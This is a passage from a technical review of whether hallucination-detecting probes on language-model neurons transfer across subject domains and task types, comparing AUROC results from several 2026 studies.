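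But *TriLens* (2026) tested SAPLMA on transfers among four benchmarks, and its mean AUROC fell only from 0.778 to 0.678. By the calculation above, it kept 64% of its advantage over guessing. A new detector from the same study fell from 0.907 to 0.848 and kept 86%. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a detector trained on TriviaQA and applied unchanged to DROP, a reading-comprehension set, scored from about 0.71 for a Qwen model to 0.85 for a Mistral model. SAPLMA did badly in one study and moderately well in another, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on which datasets a researcher pairs. The 78% figure is an average over six datasets and shouldn't be assumed to hold for others.

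### Law and science

Law and science were the exception to the general failure of probes to transfer between domains. The law probe averaged 0.698 on science, and the science probe averaged 0.722 on law. In Mistral-7B, they scored 0.873 and 0.845, close to the 0.929 and 0.862 of probes trained on the target domains. In Llama-3.1-8B, the science probe scored slightly higher on law than the law probe did, 0.754 to 0.747.

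Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that law and science both involve structured inference. Lawyers apply rules to facts and scientists apply principles to observations, so errors in both might come from the same reasoning process. If so, neurons would be organized by type of reasoning instead of by subject. But law and science are also the only two multiple-choice sets among the six, so the shared format could explain the result too. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the domain view, because case law and grade-school science have little subject matter in common.

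### Scores below chance

Some probes did worse than guessing on a new domain. In Nemotron, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgments, so it usually gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to false ones. In Phi, the law probe scored 0.256 on moral judgments and the science probe 0.332. Of the 150 cross-domain scores, 42 were below 0.5, although many only slightly.

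Vaddi and Vaddi interpret the low scores as active interference, in which neurons that predict hallucination in one domain predict correct answers in another. They point out that single neurons often take part in several unrelated computations, so the same neuron might help with code and interfere with moral judgment.

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the code probe's AUROC of 0.210 on Nemotron's moral judgments. That test set had 66 answers, and if half of them were false, guessing would give an AUROC between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of cases. But one problem with the interference account is that the reversals differ from model to model. The code probe scored 0.651 on moral judgments in Llama and 0.662 in Qwen. The law probe scored 0.256 on moral judgments in Phi and 0.779 in Nemotron. If errors in the two domains inherently had opposed mechanisms, the reversal should appear in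 most models.

Second, Nemotron's code probe scored only 0.563 on code, but with its output reversed it would score 0.790 on moral judgments. Whatever it detects is therefore much more closely related to moral errors than to the code errors it was trained on, which makes it hard to describe as a code-hallucination signal that interferes with another domain. A simpler possibility is that the probe partly detects which of two labels the model chose. Suppose a model's errors on code are mostly wrong "yes" answers and its errors on moral questions are mostly wrong "no" answers. A probe that detected "yes" would then score above 0.5 on code and below 0.5 on morality without detecting falsehood at all. Nobody has checked whether this happened in Nemotron.

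In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report a below-chance score with a clearer likely cause. They told a model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violated the instruction and counted as a lie. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. The training labels were mostly reversed relative to truth, so a below-chance score was to be expected. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly warns that a below-chance score alone doesn't show that a model has lost information about what is true.

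Some independent evidence indicates that real correctness signals can reverse. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separated two things a probe might read, whether an answer was correct and whether the model later judged it correct. Across mathematics and questions about films, the direction associated with correctness often reversed, while the direction associated with the model's own judgment kept its sign in all eight cross-domain tests. This supports Vaddi and Vaddi on the reversals but also suggests that a different part of the signal survives a change of domain.

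### Three explanations for the failure

Vaddi and Vaddi consider three reasons why probes might not transfer.

- **Storage.** The model keeps knowledge of different domains in different neurons, and a hallucination is a failure to retrieve it. H-Neurons would then be ordinary knowledge neurons that researchers happen to observe when they fail.
- **Reasoning.** Domains call for different computations, such as following precedent in law or matching patterns in code, and hallucinations arise when one of these goes wrong.
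- **Calibration.** The model is overconfident or underconfident to different degrees in different domains, and the probes pick up this miscalibration instead of hallucination itself.

They say that their data cannot settle the matter but prefer the first two. They think the below-chance scores suggest conflicting pathways more than separate calibration errors, and that the partial transfer between law and science fits shared reasoning. Both reasons are fairly weak, because the reversals vary a lot between models and the experiment does little to separate reasoning from the form of the answer.

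They conclude that each domain needs its own calibration, which means collecting labeled answers in the new domain and retraining the probe. This takes much more work than moving a threshold, but a new threshold wouldn't help because the transferred probes rank the answers badly. A legal assistant that also handled financial questions would need a detector for each subject, or a system that chose the right detector for each question.

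This advice doesn't depend on any of the three explanations. If a detector ranks answers in a new domain barely better than chance, its user needs a different detector.

### Whether different domains use different neurons

Vaddi and Vaddi go further and conclude that different domains activate different populations of hallucination neurons. The direct test would count the neurons that the trivia probe shares with the probes for law, science and other domains, but they do not report these overlaps.

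Such a count would need a baseline, because L1 probes select somewhat different neurons each time they are trained. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each probe on the same domain with five random seeds and measured the Jaccard similarity of the selected sets (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either). The mean was 0.467, which for two sets of equal size means that about 64% of the neurons in each also appear in the other. Cavus and colleagues got similarly unstable selections when they resampled the training data within a single dataset, but their trivia-trained probe still reached an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ. Two probes can therefore use different neurons and still detect much the same thing.

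Changing the prompt also changed the selection. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked models to think step by step before answering trivia questions, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi. They take this as evidence that step-by-step reasoning moves the signal to other neurons. If so, even one domain in one model doesn't have a fixed set of hallucination neurons.

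Another missing test is training one probe on all six domains together. Ying and colleagues ran this kind of test on five types of true and false statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one type of statement did poorly on sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, but a probe trained on all the statement types and kinds of lying did well on all of them. Poor transfer between two domains therefore doesn't rule out a shared signal, because training on one domain doesn't favor shared features over features specific to that domain.

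That study took its ethical statements from ETHICS, the same collection Vaddi and Vaddi used, and its probes did transfer between ethical and factual statements. However, the researchers supplied the statements, so the probes detected whether a statement was false, not whether the model had made a mistake.

Vaddi and Vaddi also tried to change how often three models hallucinate by multiplying the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They counted errors on 200 held-out questions per domain. Setting the activations to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.0019 within the domain and 0.0001 in other domains, and neither change is distinguishable from no effect. They conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but can't be used to control it. The result weakens their warning that suppressing the wrong domain's neurons could increase hallucination elsewhere.

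### How far the six datasets bear on hallucination

This experiment counts it as a hallucination when a model calls a neutral financial sentence "positive" or overlooks a flaw in a piece of code. Neither error resembles naming a manufacturer for a drug that doesn't exist. Of the six tasks, only TriviaQA asks the model to produce a fact in its own words. The matrix therefore compares different kinds of error as well as different subjects, and a probe might fail to transfer because a misjudged sentiment and a made-up name have little in common inside the model.

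Vaddi and Vaddi measured neurons instead of outputs, and they argue that their result must therefore reflect the model's internal computation and not surface features such as prompt format or the set of possible answers. This doesn't follow, because neurons also respond to prompt format.

Wrong labels may also have weakened the code results. *VulScribeR* (2024) describes Devign as a dataset known to contain many wrong labels, and *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) cites error rates of 20% to 71% for widely used vulnerability datasets. With only two possible answers, every wrong reference label turns a correct answer into a "hallucination" or the reverse. The label-error formula applied to NQ-Open also holds for AUROC if the errors are random and the two classes are equally common. The probes for the other five domains averaged 0.823 on their own domains. An error rate of about 37%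 would reduce that to 0.585, the code probes' score on code, so bad labels alone could explain the weak result. But they can't explain the overall failure to transfer across domains, because without code the mean is still 0.823 within domains and 0.590 across them, a loss of 72% of the probes' advantage over guessing.

The neuron measure also differs from the original. Vaddi and Vaddi leave out CETT's division by the length of the layer's full output vector, and they expand the acronym as "Contribution Estimation Through Token-level Traits". Leaving out the division wouldn't change the AUROC if it rescaled every score in a domain by the same factor, but the vector's length can vary from answer to answer and layer to layer, which would add noise. Their version also keeps the sign of the activation, while the original uses only its size, so a neuron that switched sign between domains could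 help reverse a probe's ranking. It is unknown how much these differences affected the results, but they mean the experiment is not an exact replication.

Small test sets make the individual scores unreliable. The moral test set for Llama has only 26 answers, and the trivia-trained probe scored higher on it (0.876) than the probe trained on moral judgments (0.805). Within-domain scores also differ between analyses. For Llama on finance, the transfer matrix gives 0.890, while the study's robustness analysis gives 0.662, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.529 to 0.777. Over all 30 combinations of model and domain, though, the robustness analysis averages 0.793, close to the matrix's 0.783, so the averages are much more trustworthy than the individual scores.

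Vaddi and Vaddi acknowledge several of these limits. They point out the 26 answers, say their findings are specific to the CETT measure, and allow that models of 70 billion parameters or more might have more general representations. They also accept that failed transfer is consistent with domain-specific pathways but does not prove them. They do not count the mixture of tasks as a limitation. They chose the six datasets to cover different types of knowledge, and they think this range makes the test demanding.

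They also understate earlier work by writing that Gao and colleagues tested new questions only within related domains. That study included BioASQ as an explicit cross-domain test, and its trivia-trained probes kept most of their advantage over guessing there. The six-domain experiment has no questions about biomedicine or invented entities, so the BioASQ results are more direct evidence for someone who wants to use a trivia-trained detector on questions about drugs.

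## The view that the signal is partly shared and spread over many neurons

A probe trained on trivia can work on biomedical questions even if a probe trained on biomedicine selects quite different neurons. This can happen when many neurons carry much the same information and each probe selects a different few of them. According to the intermediate view, the neurons are redundant in this way, and some signs of a false answer are common to trivia and biomedicine while others appear in only one.

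Two biomedical studies from 2026 support this view. Cavus and colleagues, at Trakya University and London's Great Ormond Street Hospital, repeated the H-Neurons experiment on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a version of it that Google adapted for medicine. *Readable but Not Controllable*, by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested probes in four models on medical exam and research questions.

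### Whether the selected neurons are special

Cavus and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open and kept those that the model answered correctly in all ten tries or in none. They trained a separate L1 probe on each set. In Gemma, the probes kept nine neurons for TriviaQA, eight for BioASQ and four for NQ-Open. A second TriviaQA run, which they used for most of the checks below, kept ten.

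A probe that works with so few neurons may not show that the model's hallucinations depend on those neurons in particular, because an L1 penalty can lead to an arbitrary choice among neurons that carry the same signal. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the prediction needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't favor either neuron. If the two are only nearly identical, a few training answers can determine which one the probe keeps. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is 4, 4 and 2 for these three options, so it favors splitting the weight evenly.

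Cavus and colleagues therefore propose five checks for any claim that a few neurons carry a behavior. Three of them use a single question set:

- For each selected neuron, they look for an unselected one whose values rise and fall with it, using a correlation above 0.7 in size as the cut-off.
- They resample the training answers five times, repeat the selection and measure the Jaccard similarity of the resulting lists.
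- They train an L2 probe and count how many of the L1 probe's neurons are among its most heavily weighted ones.

| Check on Gemma 3 4B | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a close substitute | above 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Similarity of repeated selections | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that the L2 probe also ranks highly | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

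Every result crosses its warning threshold, though BioASQ's 0.69 only barely does. Of the 22 neurons, 19 have a close substitute. Cavus and colleagues give no such figure for randomly chosen neurons, so the selected ones may be no more replaceable than the rest. Still, the result means that many other lists of neurons would have worked about as well as a given list of H-Neurons.

A separate replication on Gemma 3 4B also supports this view. *Current results*, a project page, reports 76.5% accuracy with 38 neurons on 780 separate test answers, close to the 76.9% that Gao and colleagues found on TriviaQA. It attributes the prominence of the strongest single neuron to the L1 penalty. According to *Detection Is Not Enough*, from the same project, the account based on that neuron failed all six cross-checks.

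The fourth check compares switching off the selected neurons with switching off random ones, so it concerns control more than detection. The fifth compares the lists of neurons selected using different question sets. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists share four neurons (a Jaccard similarity of 0.286), TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one (0.077), and BioASQ and NQ-Open share none.

Cavus and colleagues compare these overlaps with random draws from all 348,160 neurons. Random lists of ten and eight would share about 0.0002 neurons on average, so sharing four is far beyond chance. But chance is a very easy standard to beat, and the 0.47 similarity between repeated selections on TriviaQA alone is a more useful baseline. The similarity between trivia and biomedicine is 0.286, so a good part of the apparent difference between the two domains comes from the instability of the selection method.

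The absence of a universal neuron is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Neuron 3,593 in layer 26 is on Gemma's TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists and on MedGemma's BioASQ list. It is missing only from Gemma's BioASQ list, where all eight neurons have close substitutes, so one of these eight may have taken its place. Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 is on Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ lists and MedGemma's BioASQ list. Cavus and colleagues consider it the best candidate for a shared core, but they did not test it on its own and do not claim that it encodes hallucination.

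### Transfer in both directions

Cavus and colleagues tested each of their three probes on all three sets, which shows whether transfer works equally well in both directions. The table gives each probe's AUROC in Gemma 3 4B, with balanced accuracy in parentheses.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | **0.811** (0.712) | 0.868 (0.781) | 0.721 (0.653) |
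| BioASQ | 0.626 (0.502) | **0.969** (0.913) | 0.646 (0.500) |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 (0.622) | 0.809 (0.540) | **0.702** (0.676) |

All six transferred probes rank answers better than chance. Their mean AUROC falls from 0.827 within a set to 0.726 across sets, a loss of about 31% of their advantage over chance. The loss was 78% in Vaddi and Vaddi's six-domain experiment. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Cavus and colleagues removed questions that a model gets right only some of the time, and their three sets all ask for facts.

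The NQ-Open probe has an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the neuron lists for NQ-Open and BioASQ have no neurons in common. This is the best evidence in the study that different neurons carry some of the same information. The result also means that counting shared neurons is a poor way to predict whether a detector will transfer.

But transfer is very uneven. The TriviaQA probe scores 0.868 on BioASQ, higher than on TriviaQA itself, while the BioASQ probe scores only 0.626 on TriviaQA. Part of this is easily explained: all three probes get their best score on BioASQ, so it is an easy set to be tested on. To allow for that, one can divide a transferred probe's advantage over guessing by the advantage of the probe trained on the target set:

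$$\text{TriviaQA} \to \text{BioASQ}: \frac{0.868-0.5}{0.969-0.5} \approx 0.78 \qquad \text{BioASQ} \to \text{TriviaQA}: \frac{0.626-0.5}{0.811-0.5} \approx 0.41$$

The trivia-trained probe achieves 78% of what is possible on BioASQ, and the BioASQ-trained probe achieves 41% of what is possible on TriviaQA. The asymmetry is smaller but still present.

At its original threshold, the BioASQ probe performs at about chance level on the other two sets, with balanced accuracies of 0.502 and 0.500. It seems to rely heavily on something that trivia questions lack, which could be a real sign of error specific to biomedicine or a by-product of how BioASQ's questions and labels were put together.

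### Why BioASQ is so easy for its own probe

An AUROC of 0.97 is remarkably high for a probe with eight neurons. Removing borderline questions must have helped, but it can't fully explain the score, because TriviaQA and NQ-Open went through the same filter and their probes reached only 0.81 and 0.63 to 0.70.

One possible explanation is the mixture of question types. Cavus and colleagues do not say which of BioASQ's four types they used. They call all three datasets "open-ended", which might suggest that they left out yes/no questions. They report 2,000 BioASQ samples, but Wang and colleagues found only about 1,700 distinct factoid questions in the 2026 training release. If the 2,000 samples are distinct questions from the official data, some must be of another type. Public copies of BioASQ don't show which types were used, because the copies differ. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets,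 one copy has only factoid questions, while another has full-sentence answers, some of which begin with "Yes".

The mix of question types would matter because models answer some types much more accurately than others. In the first test batch of BioASQ's *Task 14b*, the 2026 competition, one system correctly answered 94% of the yes/no questions and 43% of the factoid questions. A system in *Task 13b*, the 2025 competition, got 94% and 31%.

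Suppose a test set has 100 yes/no and 100 factoid questions, with the 2026 system's accuracies. There are then 63 wrong answers, 57 of them to factoid questions, and 137 correct answers, 94 of them to yes/no questions. A "detector" that gives every factoid answer a high score and every yes/no answer a low one has an AUROC of

$$\frac{57 \times 94 + \tfrac{1}{2}(57 \times 43 + 6 \times 94)}{63 \times 137} \approx 0.80$$

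without any information about whether a given answer is true. The competition systems were built for the task, and Gemma 3 4B may well show a smaller difference between the types. Even so, recognizing the type could supply a large part of a high score.

String matching could make this worse. If the program that Cavus and colleagues used did not require whole words, the reference answer "no" would match "not", "unknown" and "diagnosis". The program would then mark a model correct on many questions whose reference answer is "no", whatever the model answered.

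Refusals are another possible explanation. Cavus and colleagues count them as incorrect, so a question that the model declines ten times goes into the hallucinated class. Valjakka and colleagues instead told their model judge not to count a vague or non-committal answer as a hallucination unless it contradicts the reference or includes a false detail. If Gemma often declines expert biomedical questions but usually attempts trivia, a BioASQ probe could do very well on BioASQ by detecting refusals and do badly on TriviaQA, where refusals would be rare. This would match the pattern in the transfer table, but Cavus and colleagues do not report how often the model refused.

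Both explanations are inferences. A direct test would score the BioASQ probe separately on each question type, with refusals removed. If the AUROC stayed near 0.97 on factoid questions that the model attempted, neither explanation would hold.

### Results on factoid and list questions alone

Two studies that used only some of the question types found BioASQ much harder. Wang and colleagues kept the factoid and list questions and asked for only one answer to each list question, since the reference lists are often incomplete. They used GPT-5.4 instead of string matching to judge answers, and did not filter out borderline questions. Their detector is a fine-tuned copy of the answering model that rates its confidence in an answer from 0 to 9. They trained it on TriviaQA, using early snapshots of each model, and tested it on later snapshots. They compared it with self-consistency, which needs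 no training and uses the model's probability of giving an answer as its confidence. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Trained detector, TriviaQA | Trained detector, BioASQ | Self-consistency, TriviaQA | Self-consistency, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.880 | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.738 |
| Marin 8B | 0.834 | 0.739 | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.903 | 0.751 |

The trained detectors score lower on BioASQ than on TriviaQA in all three models, whereas the trivia-trained probe in Gemma scored higher. Wang and colleagues see the drop as consistent with earlier work suggesting that signs of correctness are domain-specific. But self-consistency, which is not trained on trivia, dropped by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.09 for the trained detectors. BioASQ's factoid and list questions therefore seem harder for detectors in general, and the trained detectors' drop is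 not good evidence that their signal failed to transfer. If anything, the table supports the idea that trivia and biomedicine share much of that signal.

Cui and colleagues used only factoid questions. Their best AUROCs on BioASQ were 0.70 for answers from LLaMA2-70B and GPT-4 and 0.66 for answers from Qwen3-32B. They trained a small model to imitate the large one and measured the small model's uncertainty about the large model's answer. This is harder than using a probe because the method has no access to the large model's activations.

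These studies differ from Cavus and colleagues' study in too many ways to show that question type caused the 0.97. They do suggest that a trivia-trained detector would have an AUROC nearer 0.75 or 0.80 than 0.87 on biomedical questions with short factual answers. The trivia-trained probe's 0.868 could be inflated too. If its neurons contribute less when the answer is a plain "yes" than when it is an unfamiliar gene name, the probe would benefit from the difference between question types.

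### Whether the replication exceeds the original

Cavus and colleagues write that their results exceed those of the original study on TriviaQA and BioASQ. They report "gaps" of 0.311 on TriviaQA, 0.474 on BioASQ and 0.128 on NQ-Open for their Gemma probes, compared with the 0.149, 0.150 and 0.110 they quote from Gao and colleagues.

These gaps are calculated differently. Gao and colleagues' figures are the H-Neuron probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe on random neurons, for example 76.9% − 62.0% on TriviaQA. The figures from Cavus and colleagues are AUROC minus 0.5. A probe on random neurons does better than guessing, so subtracting its accuracy gives a smaller gap than subtracting chance performance would. AUROC also often exceeds accuracy for the same probe. On BioASQ and NQ-Open, the original probes were trained on trivia, while the new ones were trained on the same dataset used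 for testing.

The original gaps match the results for Gemma-3-4B to the last digit. Cavus and colleagues used the same model, though they say the gaps come from a different model family. This match allows a much closer comparison. Gao and colleagues tested on equal numbers of true and false answers, so their accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy. The table compares trivia-trained probes in Gemma-3-4B.

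| Test set | Original accuracy | Replication, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |

The replication does worse than the original study on two sets and better on BioASQ, even though its filtered test questions should be easier. It confirms the more important point, that a sparse probe trained on trivia transfers, but gives no good reason to think the original study underestimated how well it transfers.

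### Gemma and MedGemma

If different domains relied on different hallucination neurons, training a model further on medicine might strengthen the biomedical ones and make biomedical errors easier to detect. Cavus and colleagues found no sign of this. The table gives AUROC for probes trained and tested on the same set, with balanced accuracy in parentheses.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
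|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.811 (0.712) | 0.974 (0.916) | 0.628 (0.629) |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.735 (0.658) | 0.955 (0.885) | 0.612 (0.532) |

MedGemma's probes score slightly lower than Gemma's on every set, including BioASQ. The difference on NQ-Open means little, because two runs on Gemma alone gave 0.628 and 0.702. The difference on TriviaQA is larger than the variation between runs there, so medical training may have made errors on trivia somewhat harder to detect. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the filter keeps different questions for each model, depending on which ones it can answer.

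The sets have the same order of difficulty in both models, with BioASQ easiest and NQ-Open hardest. This suggests that the questions and their labels affect the scores more than medical training does. Gemma's TriviaQA list and MedGemma's BioASQ list share three neurons, so at least some neurons are still selected when both the subject and the training change. But MedGemma started out as Gemma, so this result is not evidence about unrelated models.

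### Random neurons that detect as well as selected ones

Cavus and colleagues inferred redundancy from the instability of very short lists. *Readable but Not Controllable* tested it more directly by giving probes random neurons. The Berkeley team used three medical models (BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B) and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They pooled four question sets:

- MedMCQA, multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams
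- MedQA-USMLE, multiple-choice questions from professional medical board exams
- PubMedQA-labeled, expert-labeled questions about research papers that take a yes, no or maybe
- PubMedQA-artificial, a larger set of automatically generated questions about research papers

This gave about 21,000 answers per model. Their probe uses the neurons of a single layer when the model begins to answer. They ranked the neurons by how well each one alone separated hallucinated from correct answers, then trained probes on the top k neurons and on k random ones.

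Selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only when the probe used fewer than about 50 neurons. At about 300, random neurons did equally well. Performance peaked between 300 and 750 neurons and then declined, so 500 random neurons beat the whole layer in every model. The decline is probably due to overfitting, since a probe on the whole layer has more than 11,000 weights to fit.

An L1 probe on one layer kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, while Cavus and colleagues' probes kept two to ten from an entire model. These counts depend on the strength of the penalty and the amount of training data, so neither measures how many neurons carry the signal.

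How a neuron's contribution was measured also made little difference to detection accuracy. The team compared CETT with a simpler activation value that leaves out the neuron's outgoing weights and the length of the layer's output. The two measures' AUROCs were within about 0.005 of each other at the start of the answer, but their lists of the top 50 neurons barely overlapped, with Jaccard similarities of 0.01 to 0.04. Vaddi and Vaddi also simplified CETT, and this result makes it less likely that their simplification explains their poor transfer.

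The team conclude that the signal for medical hallucination is redundant and spread over many neurons, and that it can be read but not reliably steered. They also find that it has few dimensions. The first principal component, which is the direction along which activations vary most, gave AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.79 on its own.

### The effect of pooling four question sets

This conclusion depends on what the random neurons detect. The models' error rates differed widely across the four sets. Meditron, for example, hallucinated on 74% of the MedQA questions, 71% of MedMCQA, 35% of PubMedQA-labeled and 5% of PubMedQA-artificial. A probe can therefore score well by detecting which set a question came from, much as a BioASQ probe might by detecting the question type.

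The published counts are enough to calculate how well the question set alone predicts hallucination. Each answer gets a score equal to the model's hallucination rate on that answer's question set, so all MedQA answers get the same score. The last column of the table shows the AUROC of these scores over the pooled answers.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | First principal component | Question set alone |
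|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.719 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.791 | 0.667 |

For PMC-LLaMA, predicting from the question set alone scores 0.758, and the probe scores 0.767. For Meditron, the scores are 0.770 and 0.796. Nearly any few hundred neurons could probably distinguish a multiple-choice exam question from a question about a research paper, so the success of random neurons is weak evidence of how these two models represent hallucination. The first principal component is also weak evidence, because it may mostly separate the two formats.

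The Llama-3.1 results support the team's conclusion much better. Its probe beats the question-set baseline by almost 0.20, and probes trained and tested on one set at a time score 0.785 to 0.974. However, the comparison with random neurons uses only the pooled answers, so it is unclear how well random neurons would do within a single set.

### Transfer among medical question sets

*Readable but Not Controllable* reports in an appendix how well a detector trained on one of the four sets performs on each of the other three. The next table shows the average AUROC for each type of transfer. "Exams" means MedMCQA and MedQA, and "PubMedQA" means the labeled and artificial parts of that dataset.

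| Trained on → tested on | BioMistral | Meditron | PMC-LLaMA | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams → same exam set | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Exams → other exam set | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Exams → PubMedQA | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| PubMedQA → same PubMedQA set | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| PubMedQA → other PubMedQA set | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| PubMedQA → exams | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

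A detector trained on PubMedQA does no better than guessing on exam questions in the three medical models, and slightly better than guessing in Llama-3.1. A detector trained on exam questions transfers moderately well to PubMedQA in Llama-3.1 and BioMistral, but hardly at all in Meditron and PMC-LLaMA.

A signal can be spread over many neurons and still not carry over to new questions. If 300 random neurons are enough to detect errors on PubMedQA, all of them may be responding to some feature that only PubMedQA has. Because the signal is redundant, two probes that use different neurons can detect the same feature, but a detector transfers only if that feature also marks false answers to the new questions. The choice of training questions therefore matters more than the choice of neurons when building a detector.

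The results for PubMedQA are similar to those for BioASQ. Detectors trained on it score very well on other PubMedQA questions in three of the four models, but they transfer badly to questions in another format. A very high in-domain score may therefore mean that a detector has learned something peculiar to its training set. Llama-3.1's MedMCQA detector is a partial exception, with an AUROC of 0.859 on MedMCQA and 0.762 on MedQA.

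The PubMedQA detectors fail on exam questions, but all four sets are medical, so the cause cannot be a change of subject as broad as the one from trivia to biomedicine. The exams differ from PubMedQA mainly in the task the model has to do.

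## Does a new subject or a new kind of task cause the failure?

When researchers move a detector from trivia to another question set, they often change both the subject and the kind of task. The new questions may be about genes or court cases instead of films, and the model may have to choose an option or classify a text instead of producing a name.

Most tests with good transfer changed the subject but kept short factual questions. On BioASQ's biomedical questions, the probes that Gao and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues trained on trivia kept about three quarters of their advantage over guessing. Tests where transfer failed often changed the task as well. In Vaddi and Vaddi's six-domain experiment, only the trivia questions required the model to state a fact in its own words, and the probes lost 78% of their advantage.

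This pattern suggests that a new task harms detection more than a new subject does. But it comes from comparing studies that also used different models, labels and probes. The results are less clear in experiments that allow a more direct comparison.

### Seven datasets and the directions of their probes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a linear probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. The probe read the hidden state at the token that ends the answer. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general-knowledge questions. The other datasets are SQuAD, BioASQ and two sets of arithmetic word problems, SVAMP and GSM8K. The researchers used three models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a model judge labeled the answers.

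Detectors trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA also worked on the other two, but they did not transfer well between these sets and BioASQ or the arithmetic sets. A change of task does not easily explain this pattern. Detectors transferred between TriviaQA and the other two general-knowledge sets even though only the TriviaQA prompts included a passage to read, and they transferred poorly with BioASQ even though it also asks for facts.

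The BioASQ result also conflicts with the good transfer that Gao and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues probed only the tokens that state the answer, whereas the hidden state at the end of a response may also reflect the response's length and form. If the BioASQ questions included yes/no and summary questions, the form of the answer would have changed along with the subject.

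Azizian and colleagues explain the failures geometrically. A linear probe's weights θ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the cosine similarity of two probes measures how closely their directions agree:

$$\cos(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \frac{\theta_1^\top \theta_2}{\|\theta_1\|\,\|\theta_2\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a similarity above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues describe these pairs as near-orthogonal, which is too strong. Their main model's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so 0.3 would be far above chance.

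Cosine similarity is also an imperfect predictor of transfer, because two probes that read different but redundant entries of the hidden state can have a cosine of 0 and still give identical scores. In the experiment, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation. Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to the geometry, but a correlation of this size doesn't establish that it caused them.

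### From trivia to reading comprehension

The transfer from TriviaQA to DROP in *When the Wrong Key Wins* is further evidence that a new kind of task alone does not cause the failure. Many DROP questions require the model to add, subtract or compare numbers from a passage.

The detector is a logistic regression that combines features from the hidden states with the effects of deleting words from the prompt. To measure these effects, it blanks out the prompt two words at a time and records how much each deletion changes the model's preference for its own answer over an alternative. It then removes the most influential pair of words and repeats the process. The table gives the detector's AUROC, and the last column gives the transferred detector's advantage over guessing as a fraction of the advantage of a detector trained on DROP.

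| Model | TriviaQA, in-domain | TriviaQA → DROP | DROP, in-domain | Share of the possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 50% |

The transferred AUROCs average 0.756, although the study's text gives 0.722. At either average, the detectors kept a large part of their signal. Changing the task was not enough to reduce them to chance, which would be an AUROC near 0.5.

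The two tasks may be more alike than their names suggest, though. The TriviaQA prompts apparently included retrieved text, so the model had something to read in both cases. But the TriviaQA questions offered a choice between the right answer and one wrong answer, while DROP required a free-form answer. The task therefore did change, but not from closed-book trivia to reading comprehension.

The same study also changed the subject while keeping the task fixed. Its main dataset, ScientistQA, consists of questions about which of two scientists fits a description. The researchers wrote similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, and used them to test detectors trained only on the scientist questions. The AUROC of a version that used ordinary hidden states, without deletions, fell from 0.894 to 0.854 in Llama, from 0.807 to 0.695 in Mistral and from 0.762 to 0.627 in Qwen. The Llama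 detector kept 90% of its advantage over guessing, but the Qwen detector kept only 48%. The new questions also differed in difficulty, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but a new subject can apparently weaken a detector considerably even when the task stays the same.

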